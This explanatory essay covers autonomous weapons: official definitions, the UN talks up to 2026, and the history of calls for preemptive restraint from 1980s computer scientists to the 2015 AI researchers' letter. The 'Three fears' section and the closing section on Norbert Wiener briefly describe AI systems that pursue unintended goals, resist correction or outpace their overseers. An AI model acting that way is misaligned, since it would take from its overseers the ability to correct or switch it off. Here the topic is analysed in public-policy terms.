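# Killer Robots and the Argument That AI Must Be Restrained Before It Is Deployed

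## What counts as a killer robot

Campaigners and newspapers use "killer robot" to mean an autonomous weapon, one that, once activated, selects and attacks targets without further human action. Computer scientists began warning about such weapons in the 1980s. From 2007, they and a growing number of campaigners argued that states should restrain the weapons before armies deployed them, because restraint afterwards would fail or be far harder. Others soon made the same argument about artificial intelligence in general, often with pictures from the Terminator films. Governments have discussed autonomous weapons at the United Nations since 2014. By December 2026, they had agreed on a description of the weapons but had not agreed to negotiate a treaty.

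Whether killer robots have already been deployed depends on how they are defined. Navies have had guns that shoot down missiles by themselves since 1980, so a ban "before deployment" is decades late under a wide definition. A very narrow definition may not cover any existing weapon.

### The official definitions

Most other definitions follow the one from the US Department of Defense. *Exploring the 2023 US Directive on Autonomy in Weapon Systems* quotes the department's Directive 3000.09 of November 2012, which covered any weapon that, once activated, "can select and engage targets without further intervention by a human ...", where "engage" means attack. The version reissued in January 2023, the department's *Autonomy in Weapon Systems* (2023), drops the word "human". This changes little, because the glossary defines an operator as a person. Human Rights Watch (2023), which wants a treaty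 on these weapons, also concluded that the old definition remains in place.

US policy allows the armed forces to develop and use autonomous weapons, according to the Congressional Research Service's *Defense Primer* (2026), written for members of Congress. Some news reports have wrongly described the directive as a ban. It requires senior officials to approve most such weapons twice, before formal development and again before fielding. This is a form of restraint before deployment, but it is internal, and the deputy secretary of defense can waive it in cases of urgent military need.

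The International Committee of the Red Cross (ICRC, 2026), which promotes the laws of war and monitors respect for them, defines autonomous weapons in almost the same words as the Pentagon. States did not collectively agree on a characterization until 4 September 2026, when the UN's Group of Governmental Experts, the forum in which diplomats and military specialists discuss the subject, adopted a report containing one. According to EJIL: Talk!'s *Characterizing Lethal Autonomous Weapon Systems* (2026), the characterization covers a combination of weapons and technological components that can identify, select and engage a target, resulting in loss of life, "without intervention by a human being operating the system".

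In all of these definitions, "select" refers to finding individual targets. People decide what kinds of thing to attack and give the weapon a target profile, such as the shape, heat signature or speed of a military vehicle, to use the ICRC's examples. The weapon then searches an area and attacks whatever matches. In the legal study *Target Selection by Autonomous Weapon Systems*, Sari (2026) describes a division of labour in which the operator picks the category of target and the machine finds a particular member of it. This need not involve AI, since air-defence systems can be autonomous weapons and generally run on simple rules.

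### In, on and out of the loop

Military writers often describe a weapon's autonomy by a person's place in the control loop, the cycle in which the weapon senses, decides and fires. A weapon with a person in the loop attacks only targets that a person has chosen. The Pentagon calls such weapons semi-autonomous. A weapon with a person on the loop finds and attacks targets by itself while an operator watches and can stop it. A weapon with a person out of the loop finds and attacks targets by itself with nobody able to intervene.

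The Pentagon counts a weapon as autonomous whether a person supervises it and can call off an attack ("on the loop") or cannot intervene ("out of the loop"), because in neither case does the person choose the target. A supervisor's power to intervene is more useful when there is more time to act. A supervisor may have minutes to stop a slow underwater vehicle, but only a second or two to stop a gun that is firing at an incoming missile. The Pentagon's directive asks for designs that let operators intervene "before unacceptable levels of damage occur", but this design goal does not guarantee that they will be able to do so in combat.

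Even when people are "out of the loop", they have already chosen the target profile, the place and the hour of launch. The directive also requires the weapon to finish its attacks within a period and an area that fit the commander's intentions. If it cannot, it must break off or request further input from the operator.

### Five hard cases

A landmine kills without any further act by the soldier who laid it, so it looks autonomous on a plain reading of "once activated". The Pentagon excludes mines by name, and most delegations at the UN leave them out too. According to Sari, the delegations regard an older protocol on mines as adequate, and a mine doesn't choose between possible targets but reacts to whatever sets it off. This offers little reassurance to anyone worried about indiscriminate killing, since a weapon that can't distinguish between targets is hardly better than one that does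 so badly. The International Committee of the Red Cross (ICRC) evidently sees the similarity. Its *Working Paper Submitted to the CCW Group of Governmental Experts* (2026) proposed a ban on autonomous weapons "triggered by the presence, proximity or contact" of people, which is close to the older protocol's definition of a mine.

The US Navy brought the Phalanx, a radar-guided gun, into service in 1980, and more than twenty other states have since adopted it. It searches for missiles and aircraft, identifies which are threats, tracks them, fires, and checks whether it has hit, all without operator input during the engagement. Under the definition in the Pentagon's directive, it is a supervised autonomous weapon. But the directive exempts such weapons from senior review when they defend crewed ships or bases against sudden or massed attack, provided they fire at objects and not at people.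 British officials took a different view in 2018. They argued that the Phalanx detects targets within parameters set by a controller and does not select them by its own reasoning, a standard under which hardly any existing weapon would count as autonomous.

The Harpy, an Israeli loitering munition, is the clearest case for inclusion. A loitering munition is a drone with a warhead that circles over an area until it finds something to strike. The Harpy detects radar emissions, compares them with a library of hostile signatures, and attacks a match without further human confirmation. Its operators have chosen only a class of target, "enemy radars of these types", and under the Pentagon's glossary a general class does not count as a target selected by an operator. The Harpy also qualifies under the UN text. According to a United Nations transcript of 4 September 2026, the chair of the expert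 group, Dutch ambassador Robert in den Bosch, said that a system falls within the characterization if it determines for itself which objects in a category to attack. A missile that homes on one particular radar, chosen before launch, falls outside it. Sari points out that the difference between the two narrows as the operator widens the area in which the missile may look for a target.

A drone is harder to classify if its operator picks a target on a screen and then loses the radio link, perhaps to jamming, while the drone keeps its lock and finishes the attack. The Pentagon treats this as semi-autonomous because a person chose the target and the software only steered. The UN characterization also excludes attacks in which personnel have determined the specific target. But if the drone loses sight of its target and locks on to a similar vehicle nearby, the software has made the choice, though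 an observer on the ground would see no difference. The two texts differ on weapons with both semi-autonomous and autonomous modes. The Pentagon puts these through its review for autonomous weapons, even if crews mean to use the autonomous mode rarely. In den Bosch said that capability is the test under the UN text, yet the exclusion depends on what personnel did before a given attack, so the same drone might be an autonomous weapon on one flight and not on the next.

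None of these definitions covers software that only recommends targets, because it applies no force. SIPRI, the Stockholm peace research institute, notes that Israel has reportedly used such software in Gaza, and that some participants in the UN talks think it raises the same concerns. An officer who approves a long list of machine-made suggestions at a few seconds each is nominally in the loop but may have little control over the decisions. The wording adopted in September 2026 may cover some of this software. Earlier drafts, including the CCW GGE on LAWS's *Rolling Text* (2025), referred to "functionally integrated" components, while the adopted text requires only that the components operate together. Sari argues in the EJIL: Talk! post that, read literally, this could cover a sensor or an analysis program merely because it may feed data to an autonomous weapon. In den Bosch maintained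 that the new wording did not change the meaning.

### Why states disagree

Some of the dispute is over single words. A provisional text of November 2024, quoted by the Congressional Research Service (2025), covered systems that "identify and/or select" targets. The adopted text joins the functions with "and", so fewer systems qualify because each must perform all of them. Delegations also argued through 2025 over "lethal". Reaching Critical Will's *CCW Report, Vol. 13, No. 4* records opponents' objection that death is an effect of using a weapon, not a property of the weapon. In den Bosch again relied on capability, so an autonomous system that can kill counts even when its users aim it at objects. *The Future of Warfare*, from the Lieber Institute at West Point, adds "human control" and "intervention" to the terms that governments interpret differently. The definition is unsettled even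 within the United States. In July, Tan (2026) complained in *The Pentagon’s Autonomous Weapons Definitions Don’t Need an Overhaul* that nobody could agree on what "autonomous weapons" means.

States' interests probably shape the definition as much as semantics do. A state that relies on automatic guns to protect its ships has reason to want them excluded from any definition that a future ban might use, or at least exempted from the ban.

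### Law, human control and consensus

International humanitarian law, the rules for the conduct of war, binds states and people, not machines. Those who plan an attack must tell civilians from combatants, must not cause civilian harm out of proportion to the military gain, and must do everything feasible to verify that a target is lawful. Autonomous weapons make the duty to verify harder to meet, because the operator does not know in advance which object the weapon will strike. The International Committee of the Red Cross (ICRC) suggests that the operator must complete the check before launch. Sari thinks the operator cannot fully do this, because the duty concerns the actual person or object under attack, which nobody has identified until the weapon finds it. A target may also stop being lawful before the strike, as in the ICRC's example of a civilian bus that carries troops for a while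 and then returns to civilian service. This risk is much lower for a tank or a warship, so the ICRC would confine autonomous weapons to objects that are military by nature.

Campaigners want the law to require meaningful human control, which means that a person must understand, supervise and be able to stop a use of force. This standard differs from the definitions above in the case of the drone that has lost its radio link, because a person chose its target but can no longer stop it. The United States prefers "appropriate levels of human judgment over the use of force", which the Lieber Institute's *Human Responsibility Retained* describes as a flexible standard. The 2026 report refers to both control and judgment, and Turkey joined the consensus on the understanding that neither word creates a new legal standard. Russian diplomats accepted that human control matters but wanted each state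 to decide what form it takes, according to the transcript of a preparatory meeting for the United Nations' *Seventh Review Conference of the High Contracting Parties*.

These talks take place under the Convention on Certain Conventional Weapons (CCW), a treaty with 128 member states that restricts particular weapons through separate protocols. Its members decide by consensus, so a proposal passes only if no member objects. Human Rights Watch's *UN Talks on Killer Robots Ends with Calls for Negotiations Growing* (2026) reports that 70 members, more than half, favoured treaty negotiations in September. Jurist's *UN arms conference falls short of treaty mandate on autonomous weapons* (2026) reports that the review conference in November gave no mandate to negotiate because the United States and Russia opposed one. The title of Ziegler's *Geneva talks on autonomous weapons end with minimal consensus*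 (2026) is a fair description of the result.

The consensus rule also affects the content of the texts that pass. The same two governments were among those that weakened the September report, which, according to Human Rights Watch, lost references to design and development. That is a serious loss for anyone who wants restraint before deployment, because restraint would have to happen at those stages, although the report keeps some measures for reducing risk earlier in a weapon's life. The argument for the rule is that it keeps the states that build these weapons in the talks. British diplomats spoke of a way forward that "can command broad support". Austrian diplomats replied, in effect, that another round of discussion would settle nothing.

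### Three fears under one name

People who say "killer robots" may fear quite different things. One fear is that a weapon will work exactly as its makers intended, attacking whatever matches its target profile, but will be unable to recognise that the target is wounded or trying to surrender. The ICRC finds it hard to imagine realistic combat in which autonomous weapons aimed at people would not carry a significant risk of such violations of the laws of war. Russia's delegation, by contrast, expects these weapons to reduce harm in war. The dispute is largely about facts, namely what sensors and software can recognise and how soldiers perform at the same task.

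Another fear is that the weapons will spread widely. The Red Cross warns that armed groups, criminals and terrorists could get them, and that police forces might turn them on civilians. Better machine judgment would not remove this danger, because a weapon that reliably picks out its targets is more useful to someone planning a massacre. A rule that binds only the armed forces of states would not apply to that person.

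These two fears began the arms debate, which later grew into the Campaign to Stop Killer Robots and is now informed by reports from recent wars. The fear that machines will turn on humanity belongs to the debate about advanced AI. It concerns systems that pursue goals their makers did not intend and are capable enough to resist correction. A Phalanx or a Harpy has no such goals and cannot resist correction. A dangerous AI system need not be a weapon, and the Pentagon's directive excludes unarmed vehicles and autonomous cyberspace tools. *International humanitarian law and policy on Autonomous weapons*, from the International Committee of the Red Cross, opens with the statement that autonomous weapons are "not a work of science fiction from a distant dystopian future".

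The two debates share the phrase "loss of control", which causes confusion. In the arms debate it usually means that a commander can no longer foresee or limit what a weapon will hit. Researchers who work on AI safety, the prevention of serious harm from AI systems, more often mean that a system's makers can no longer correct it or switch it off. The Pentagon's list of ways an autonomous weapon can fail includes coding errors, jamming, enemy hacking and situations that nobody anticipated, but not a machine with aims of its own.

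## How the public debate began, 1985 to 2015

By the mid-1980s, American computer scientists were campaigning against artificial intelligence in weapons, and magazines were covering the subject. *Newsweek* ran an article called "Birth of the Killer Robots" in June 1984, and the computing magazine *Byte* printed one on autonomous weapons and human responsibility in January 1985. Both are listed in the *Bibliography* of a Stanford University student project on the subject. Over the next thirty years, critics' reasons for urgency changed. In the 1980s, they thought the machines would be too unreliable for war. By July 2015, when AI researchers published an open letter about autonomous weapons, the main fear was that the weapons would work well and cost little.

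### Computer scientists against military AI

The critics of the 1980s were responding to two American programmes, both launched in 1983. President Ronald Reagan's Strategic Defense Initiative (SDI), nicknamed "Star Wars", aimed to destroy Soviet nuclear missiles in flight. The Strategic Computing Initiative, run by the Pentagon's research agency DARPA, aimed to create machine intelligence for the armed forces, at a cost of about $600 million over five years. Its first three projects were a self-driving vehicle, an electronic assistant for pilots and a system to help naval commanders manage a battle. DARPA's published plan, *Strategic Computing* (1983), also described future "completely autonomous land, sea, and air vehicles" capable of reconnaissance and attack missions.

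DARPA's planners argued that the armed forces needed computers that could adapt to surprises, and they cited a radar failure in a recent conflict. Four aircraft came over the horizon together and then split up in four directions, a tactic that the designers of the computer-controlled radar had not foreseen. The radar jittered around the middle of the group until it lost all four. Engineers needed several days to write new software at home and fly it out to the radar sites. The planners admitted that commanders were uneasy about autonomous systems, particularly during the transition from peace to war, when the rules for opening fire can change quickly.

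Another motive was the Soviet advantage in conventional weapons. According to Stanford University's *Arguments For*, which draws on the writings of the activist Gary Chapman, the Soviet side had two or three times as many in some categories, and the Pentagon hoped that computers would make up the difference. Autonomous weapons could also reduce American deaths and operate on ground contaminated by nuclear, biological or chemical weapons. Chapman objected that soldiers would be at the mercy of complex machines and have less and less control over their own fate.

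Chapman ran Computer Professionals for Social Responsibility (CPSR), the main group behind the protest. *From closed world discourse to digital utopianism* (Finn and DuPont, 2020) traces the group to a mailing list about nuclear war that researchers at Xerox's laboratory in Palo Alto started in 1981. Members disagreed about whether to argue that the military use of computers was wrong or that it would not work. Brian Cantwell Smith, the first president, favoured the technical argument, which became the group's usual approach.

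Smith, Severo Ornstein and Lucy Suchman made this case in the *Bulletin of the Atomic Scientists* in 1984. They wrote that AI systems, like all computer systems, may act inappropriately in situations nobody has anticipated, so nobody should rely on them for decisions with potentially devastating consequences. DARPA's own story about the radar involved the same weakness. DARPA treated it as a reason to build more intelligent machines, but CPSR thought those machines would also fail in unanticipated situations.

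The argument was strongest against SDI, because nobody could test a missile shield under a real Soviet attack. In June 1985 Jonathan Jacky of the University of Washington published "The 'Star Wars' Defense Won't Compute" in *The Atlantic*. Jacky says in *Against artificial intelligence in weapons*, a later collection of these writings, that he believes it was the first popular magazine article to explain that software would be a serious problem for the project. In the same year David Parnas, a computer scientist who did not share all of CPSR's objections to military work, resigned from an SDI advisory panel because he thought the goals unattainable. Defenders of the project replied that programmers could prove parts of the software correct and test the whole system in simulated battles harsher than a real one. Critics answered that an enemy might attack in a way the simulation's designers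 had not imagined.

Much of the protest concerned nuclear war, and a missile shield is very different from a robot that hunts people. Borning (1987), for instance, examined false alerts in the American warning system and accepted that nuclear strategies with such short warning times required computers. But some critics did write about weapons that choose their own targets. In March 1987, Jacky complained in the RISKS Digest (1987), an online forum about computer hazards, that a magazine had confused three kinds of weapon. With a guided weapon, a soldier picks the target and steers the weapon all the way. With a "fire and forget" weapon, a soldier picks the target and the weapon finds its own way there. An autonomous weapon picks the target itself. The Pentagon wrote a very similar distinction into policy in 2012.

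Jacky doubted that computers could yet do the last of these jobs. The magazine had described a bomb that would fly along a planned route until it detected something matching a stick-figure picture of a target, such as a railway bridge. It had also described SADARM, an Army munition that would float down on a small parachute, scan for the "telltale signatures" of self-propelled guns and fire at whatever it found. Jacky wanted to know what those signatures were and how well they distinguished one vehicle from another. In the post, he asked for tests rather than a ban, because experiments could settle part of the dispute between the weapons' supporters and critics.

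Chapman went much further. *The Divided Mind of …* (Beers, 1987), a magazine article about AI designers in Silicon Valley, describes him taking a publicity photograph of the Robotic Ranger from his desk. The Ranger was an experimental vehicle with four wheels, two gun-like barrels and a camera. Its manufacturer, Grumman, advertised "autonomous target acquisition" and the ability to tell friend from foe. A company representative pointed out that a person at the other end of a three-kilometre optical fibre could override the robot's decision to fire. In current terms, that person would be "on the loop" and the Ranger a supervised autonomous weapon.

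Chapman told Beers that such "killer robots" would be the next crisis in scientific ethics, comparable in historical significance to the development of nuclear weapons, because they would remove the human component from warfare. He believed that the Geneva Conventions already outlawed them. After consulting lawyers, including Telford Taylor, a former chief American prosecutor at Nuremberg, he planned to take the case to the United Nations and the World Court and to start a public campaign. No government or UN body took up the matter, and Chapman could not bring it to the World Court himself because the court hears disputes only between states and gives opinions only to UN bodies.

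Other critics tried to restrain the technology from inside the companies. Beers interviewed a 26-year-old engineer whose firm had just won a contract for part of the Army's battle management system. The engineer and fifteen colleagues had asked managers to tell all employees about Pentagon proposals before submitting them, to stop seeking security clearances for AI designers, and to require anyone considering a military project to hear their co-workers' arguments first. They expected to be heard because the firm could not easily replace them.

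That bargaining power had limits, because the Pentagon paid for most of the field. Beers quotes rough estimates that three-quarters of American computer research by then had military funding and military aims. The military had supported AI since the late 1950s, but as *Computing, research, and war* (1989) points out, it only began tying the research to specific products in the 1980s. This was the closest the 1980s debate came to an argument that it was too late for restraint. Supporters of Strategic Computing hoped, and its critics feared, that the money would shape computer science for generations.

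### Why the warning faded

The programmes that had provoked the protest shrank or changed. The United States never built the space-based shield. DARPA had spent more than $1 billion on Strategic Computing by 1993, according to War on the Rocks. *Computer technology*, a book review in Issues in Science and Technology, describes how a wider government initiative for supercomputers and networks absorbed the artificial intelligence effort after about 1990. The Gulf War of 1991 had improved the reputation of computerised weapons. The students at Stanford University called the war an overwhelming success for semi-autonomous and fully autonomous weapons.

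CPSR was also in trouble. Finn and DuPont report that its membership peaked at 3,100 in 1988–89, just as the Cold War was ending, then fell to 2,100 by 1991 and 1,800 by 1995. Foundation grants dried up, and Chapman left. In 1990 the new Electronic Frontier Foundation, which defended freedom online, gave the group $275,000, its largest donation ever, for work on civil liberties. Some founders objected that civil liberties were a subject for lawyers, on which computer scientists had no special authority. Jeff Johnson, a board member, wanted to revive the work on the reliability of military computers, which he thought was still relevant despite world events. The group turned to privacy and free speech anyway.

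CPSR's technical argument had also tied the group's fortunes to particular machines. The argument that a weapon's software will fail becomes less urgent when the government stops trying to build the weapon, and weaker whenever software improves. CPSR's members also had moral objections, but they had chosen not to put them first. The group closed in 2013, the year a new campaign against killer robots began.

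### Armed robots in Iraq

Noel Sharkey, a professor of artificial intelligence and robotics at the University of Sheffield, reopened the subject in the *Guardian* in August 2007. The US Army had just sent its first armed ground robots to Iraq, three small tracked vehicles with machine guns. A soldier aimed and fired each gun by remote control, so they were not autonomous weapons. Sharkey acknowledged that most military robots were extensions of human fighters. He thought such machines raised no ethical questions beyond those of an ordinary air strike, but he worried about what would follow them.

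Sharkey based the forecast on official plans. Congress had set a goal that a third of ground combat vehicles should be unmanned by 2015, and robots were integral to Future Combat Systems, a $230 billion US Army modernisation project. A US National Research Council study urged the military to exploit autonomous vehicles "aggressively". Sharkey added that South Korea and Israel had already put armed robots on their borders. But the Pentagon cancelled Future Combat Systems in 2009, and the Army came nowhere near the 2015 goal.

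Sharkey's main objection was that computers could not tell who was a legitimate target. A robot might shoot a child who held out an ice cream for it to share, or fail to distinguish a bus full of soldiers from one full of schoolchildren. A US Navy document had proposed avoiding this problem by letting machines target only other machines, while people targeted people. Sharkey replied that a robot cannot hit a weapon without hitting the person using it. The US Army was funding research on an artificial conscience for robot soldiers, but Sharkey suspected that the promise of this research would calm opposition while armies deployed machines that were not ready.

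Sharkey ended the article by urging states to agree on laws and ethical rules for such robots "before it is too late". With prices falling and the technology getting easier, he expected an arms race that would be hard to stop. His case for urgency depended on this prediction that competition would push armies to deploy the robots even if they were incompetent. Without it, a government might accept the point about children and ice cream and still see no hurry, assuming that generals will not buy weapons that don't work.

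Sharkey published a longer version in the winter 2008 newsletter of Scientists for Global Responsibility. He added that autonomous robots would break three principles of just war, because they would be outside the chain of command's control, could not reliably distinguish combatants from others, and could not measure whether the suffering they caused was excessive. He also argued that it would be hard to say who was responsible for a fatal mistake. His new reason for acting early was that autonomous weapons would probably arrive piecemeal, with little warning, so there might never be an obvious moment to object.

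Even then, Sharkey did not call outright for a ban. He asked for discussion and legislation on "how, where and when" armies could use such robots, which left room for some uses. He complained that states would hand life-and-death decisions to machines "not bright enough to be called stupid". This objection concerned the machines of 2008 and does not show what states should do about better ones.

### Responsibility and the first arms control group

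Robert Sparrow, an Australian philosopher, made an argument that applied even to intelligent machines. His paper "Killer Robots", published in the *Journal of Applied Philosophy* in 2007, imagines an aircraft controlled by an advanced AI that deliberately bombs enemy soldiers who have clearly shown that they want to surrender. A human pilot who did this would be committing a war crime and could stand trial. Sparrow asks who should be held responsible when an AI does it.

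Sparrow first considers blaming the programmers. They may have warned the army that the system could attack the wrong people, in which case the blame passes to whoever chose to use it. A system that learns and makes its own choices will also do things that its programmers could neither predict nor control. He then considers the commanding officer, since armies already hold officers responsible for weapons that sometimes miss, such as long-range artillery. Sparrow replies that the more a machine's choices are its own, the less fair it is to blame an officer for them. Finally, he considers blaming the machine itself, but it cannot suffer, so nobody can punish it in any meaningful sense.

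Sparrow holds that a war can be fought justly only if somebody can be held responsible for the deaths in it. He finds nobody who can be held responsible for deaths caused by autonomous weapons, so he concludes that using them would be unethical. The argument is strongest for machines more sophisticated than any army had in 2007. For a simple weapon that attacks whatever matches a target profile, the comparison with artillery seems much more convincing, because the officer knows roughly what the weapon will do and has chosen to accept the risk. The argument also gives no reason to act before such weapons are deployed, since, if sound, it would be equally sound afterwards.

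In September 2009 Sharkey and Sparrow, with the physicist Jürgen Altmann and the philosopher Peter Asaro, founded the International Committee for Robot Arms Control in Sheffield. In their founding statement, they called on governments to begin urgent discussions about an arms control regime and to consider prohibiting the development, deployment and use of armed autonomous systems, on the principle that machines should not decide to kill people. They also proposed limits on the range and weapons of remotely controlled machines, and a ban on nuclear-armed ones. They considered the discussions urgent because military robots were developing rapidly and risked making it easier to start a war. Even robots that made no mistakes would carry this risk, because a government may be readier to fight if it risks no soldiers of its own.

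By 2012 Sharkey was explicitly calling for a ban. "The Evitability of Autonomous Robot Warfare", published in the *International Review of the Red Cross*, explains in more detail why he thought computers would fail to distinguish civilians from combatants. Their sensors and vision software were inadequate. Programmers also had no usable definition of a civilian to give them, since the 1977 protocol to the Geneva Conventions defines civilians only as people who are not combatants. And robots lacked the common sense and situational awareness that soldiers use in doubtful cases. Sharkey blamed some of the confusion about what robots can do on language. If military researchers describe a robot as "ethical" or "humane", officials may believe it has abilities it lacks and come to see its adoption as inevitable.

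### "Losing Humanity"

The subject reached a much wider public on 19 November 2012, when Human Rights Watch and Harvard Law School's International Human Rights Clinic published *Losing Humanity: The Case against Killer Robots*. *Losing Humanity* conceded that fully autonomous weapons did not yet exist, but cited some experts who expected them within twenty to thirty years. Its definition of "fully autonomous" included weapons with no human in or on the loop, as well as weapons whose human supervisors had very little real power to intervene.

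Whether a ban on autonomous weapons could still be preemptive in 2012 depended on how one defined them. *Losing Humanity*, a Human Rights Watch report published that November, treated the Phalanx and similar automatic defences, along with armed sentry robots in South Korea and Israel, as steps towards full autonomy. By that definition, there was still time to ban the weapons before they existed. Two days after the report, the Pentagon issued Directive 3000.09, whose wider definition of autonomous weapons included the Phalanx, which was already in use.

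Human Rights Watch and the Harvard clinic then applied the tests of international humanitarian law. A 1977 protocol to the Geneva Conventions requires states to review whether using a new weapon would be illegal, and the two organisations urged states to start these reviews early in development. Telling civilians from combatants is difficult when fighters wear no uniform and the best clue is a person's behaviour. The report gives the example of a frightened mother who runs after her two children, shouting at them to stop playing with toy guns near a soldier. A human soldier could understand the scene, but a robot might register two armed people and a third running towards it.

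Proportionality is harder still, because soldiers must weigh civilian harm against military gain case by case. The legal standard is what a reasonable commander would decide, and the report objects that nobody can write out those decisions in advance for every situation. Military necessity raises a similar problem, since a robot might be unable to tell whether a soldier it had already wounded was still a threat. The report also invokes the Martens Clause, an old provision that protects people under the principles of humanity and the dictates of public conscience where no specific treaty applies. The campaigners argued that many people would find these weapons shocking, and that this should count in law.

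These are predictions about what software will be able to do, so anyone who expects software to improve enough can accept all the legal rules and still reject the conclusion. The report therefore also examined proposals for programs that would keep a robot within the law, and found them unconvincing. It added that robots lack the compassion that sometimes stops soldiers from killing people even when ordered to, so a dictator could use robots against a crowd without fear of mutiny. That objection would still apply if robots became much better at recognizing targets.

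Human Rights Watch's *Shaking the Foundations*, a 2014 report on the same weapons in policing, restates the argument about accountability, which resembles Sparrow's but follows the law more closely. A commander is liable for crimes by subordinates that he should have foreseen and could have prevented or punished. He might be unable to foresee a crime by an autonomous robot, would have difficulty preventing it and could not punish the robot. American defence contractors are generally immune from lawsuits over weapon design, and victims in a distant war seldom have the money to sue. People who build or deploy a robot with the clear intention of committing a crime would still be guilty in the ordinary way, so the gap in accountability is limited to accidents and misjudgments.

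*Losing Humanity* asked states to prohibit the development, production and use of fully autonomous weapons through a binding international treaty and national laws. It also asked roboticists to draw up a professional code of conduct, a request that would have been familiar to CPSR. When the report came out, Steve Goose, the head of the arms division at Human Rights Watch, said the matter was urgent because the more countries invested in the technology, the harder it would be to persuade them to give it up. Sharkey had warned that states would race each other, but Goose thought a country's own spending was enough to commit it to the technology, even if it had no rival.

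### The campaign and the call for a pause

A coalition of non-governmental organisations launched the Campaign to Stop Killer Robots in London in April 2013, with Human Rights Watch as coordinator. The founding members included Sharkey's committee and the Nobel Women's Initiative, whose chair, Jody Williams, had won the Nobel Peace Prize for the campaign against landmines. That campaign had obtained its treaty after mines had killed and maimed people for decades. The new one demanded a preemptive ban on development, production and use, to prevent such harm before it began. This made the moral appeal simple, but it also meant that the campaigners had to argue from predictions, whereas the landmine campaigners could show photographs of the injured.

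In May, Christof Heyns, a South African law professor who was the UN's special rapporteur on extrajudicial killings, presented a report on autonomous weapons to the Human Rights Council in Geneva. He was more cautious than the campaigners, and accepted that the weapons might comply with the law in some circumstances, especially alongside human soldiers, and that they would not kill out of fear or revenge. But he doubted that a machine should ever have the power to decide to kill a person. He thought anyone who wanted to deploy the weapons should have to meet a high standard of proof that the particular use should be allowed.

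Heyns therefore asked states to adopt national moratoria on the production, transfer, acquisition and use of the weapons, according to Human Rights Watch's summary, and asked for an independent panel to study them. A national moratorium gives governments time to find out whether the weapons can be lawful. A state can adopt one without waiting for a treaty, but the disadvantage is that it can also end the moratorium on its own.

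When governments said they had no plans to use such weapons, Heyns replied that armed forces had first used aeroplanes, and later drones, only for surveillance, but had armed them once they saw an advantage. On this view, good intentions offer little protection once the technology is available. Heyns warned that if states waited too long, the matter would be "taken out of human hands". His examples are accurate, but they are all cases in which restraint failed, so they don't show how often it has held.

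Governments responded quickly by the standards of arms control. In November 2013 the 117 states that then belonged to the CCW agreed to hold an informal meeting of experts the following May, which began the UN talks. They committed only to discussion. Human Rights Watch still said in 2014 that the weapons did not exist. It noted that the South Korean sentry robot could identify people and shoot at them but needed a human order to fire, a detail missing from Sharkey's articles. It argued for acting immediately because states might deploy the weapons before the technology was good enough, and this might start an arms race.

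### The open letter of July 2015

AI researchers entered the debate in large numbers on 28 July 2015, when the Future of Life Institute, a charity concerned with dangers from powerful technologies, released an open letter at a major AI conference in Buenos Aires. By then, more than a thousand AI and robotics researchers had signed it, along with Stephen Hawking and Elon Musk. The institute had organised a broader letter on AI research that January. In *On the autonomy and threat of “killer robots”*, Ganascia, Tessier and Powers compare the stance of such signatories to that of Albert Einstein and Bertrand Russell, who had spoken out against nuclear weapons.

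The researchers gave the example of an armed quadcopter, a small drone with four rotors, that could search for and kill people who met certain criteria. It was quite unlike the robot soldiers of earlier articles. They thought it would be feasible to deploy such systems within years, not decades, whether or not it was legal. Stuart Russell, a Berkeley computer scientist and one of the letter's organisers, told *Popular Science* that 18 months would be enough to produce something effective and fairly reliable if it became a military priority, according to Roll Call's *Are 'Killer Robots' on the Way?* (2015). Three years earlier, *Losing Humanity* had cited estimates of twenty to thirty years. The two forecasts are partly about different machines, since a drone that kills anyone matching a description need not be able to judge proportionality or recognise a surrender.

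The letter's argument centred on how cheap autonomous weapons would be. Unlike nuclear weapons, they do not need expensive, hard-to-obtain materials, so any significant military power could mass-produce them. If one major power pressed ahead with developing them, the researchers wrote, a global arms race would be "virtually inevitable", and the weapons would become "the Kalashnikovs of tomorrow". They would then reach terrorists, dictators and warlords through the black market. The researchers listed assassination and the selective killing of an ethnic group among the tasks for which the weapons would be ideal.

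A weapon that is ideal for killing one ethnic group must be good at identifying members of that group. Sharkey had feared machines that could not tell a child with an ice cream from an enemy, while the researchers feared machines that could pick out exactly the people their owner wanted dead. Both fears can be reasonable, but better recognition software would reduce the first danger and increase the second. The letter therefore avoided the weakness of CPSR's argument, which had depended heavily on software being bad.

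The letter was about a page long and offered no evidence for its timetable or for its claim that an arms race was inevitable. Its point that the weapons would be cheap also raises a problem for the ban it proposed. If the weapons need no rare materials, inspectors have little to look for, and terrorists will not obey a treaty. The signatories' case depends on the black market getting its weapons mainly from states' mass production, as it has with Kalashnikovs. A ban could then keep the weapons scarce even if some people still built their own.

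The researchers also openly stated a professional interest. Most of them did not want to build weapons, and they feared that others who did would damage the field's reputation and provoke a public backlash that would deprive society of AI's benefits. They pointed out that chemists and biologists had broadly supported the treaties against chemical and biological weapons.

The letter's signatories wanted a narrower ban than the campaign did, covering only "offensive autonomous weapons beyond meaningful human control". Limiting the ban to offensive weapons would let navies keep their automatic guns for shooting down incoming missiles, but the letter did not explain how to classify a weapon that can both defend a border and attack across it.

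## What "too late" means

Everyone who called for early restraint warned that it would soon be too late, but they gave different reasons. Noel Sharkey feared an arms race, Steve Goose feared that money already spent would make the weapons harder to give up, and the AI researchers of 2015 feared a black market in cheap weapons. Other people worry that machines will act faster than anyone can understand them, that governments will wait until the harm is visible, or that a machine will prevent people from correcting it. Some of these problems make late restraint slower or more expensive, while others can make it impossible.

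### Speed

In *Some Moral and Technical Consequences of Automation*, the mathematician Norbert Wiener (1960) disputed the popular belief that people can always interfere with a machine they have made. Wiener had founded cybernetics, the study of control and communication in living things and machines. He wrote that a machine may act so fast that people understand what it is doing only after it has finished, just as a car may hit a wall before its driver can react to what he sees.

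Wiener's main evidence came from programs that played checkers. They reviewed past games and changed the weight they gave to factors such as the number and mobility of the pieces. After 10 to 20 hours of play and training, they could beat their programmer. Wiener concluded that these programs, which could do nothing but play checkers, had already escaped their maker's completely effective control.

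On this account, controlling a machine requires both the power to change its course and the information to know when to use that power. Wiener compared people without the information to patients with ataxia, who have healthy muscles but cannot stand up because they cannot sense the position of their bodies. If a machine handles data faster than people can follow, "we may not know, until too late, when to turn it off". He recalled the fable of the sorcerer's apprentice, who enchants a broom to carry water and cannot make it stop. If the boy had needed to look up the counter-spell in his master's library, he might have drowned first.

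Speed here is relative to how quickly people notice the harm. Another of Wiener's examples is a bottle factory programmed for maximum output, whose owner goes bankrupt with a huge stock of unsold bottles before he learns that he should have stopped production six months earlier. The factory doesn't work especially fast, but the harm builds up faster than the owner notices it, and he could have saved himself by checking the stock more often. Speed is therefore a matter of degree, except where a single action is irrevocable.

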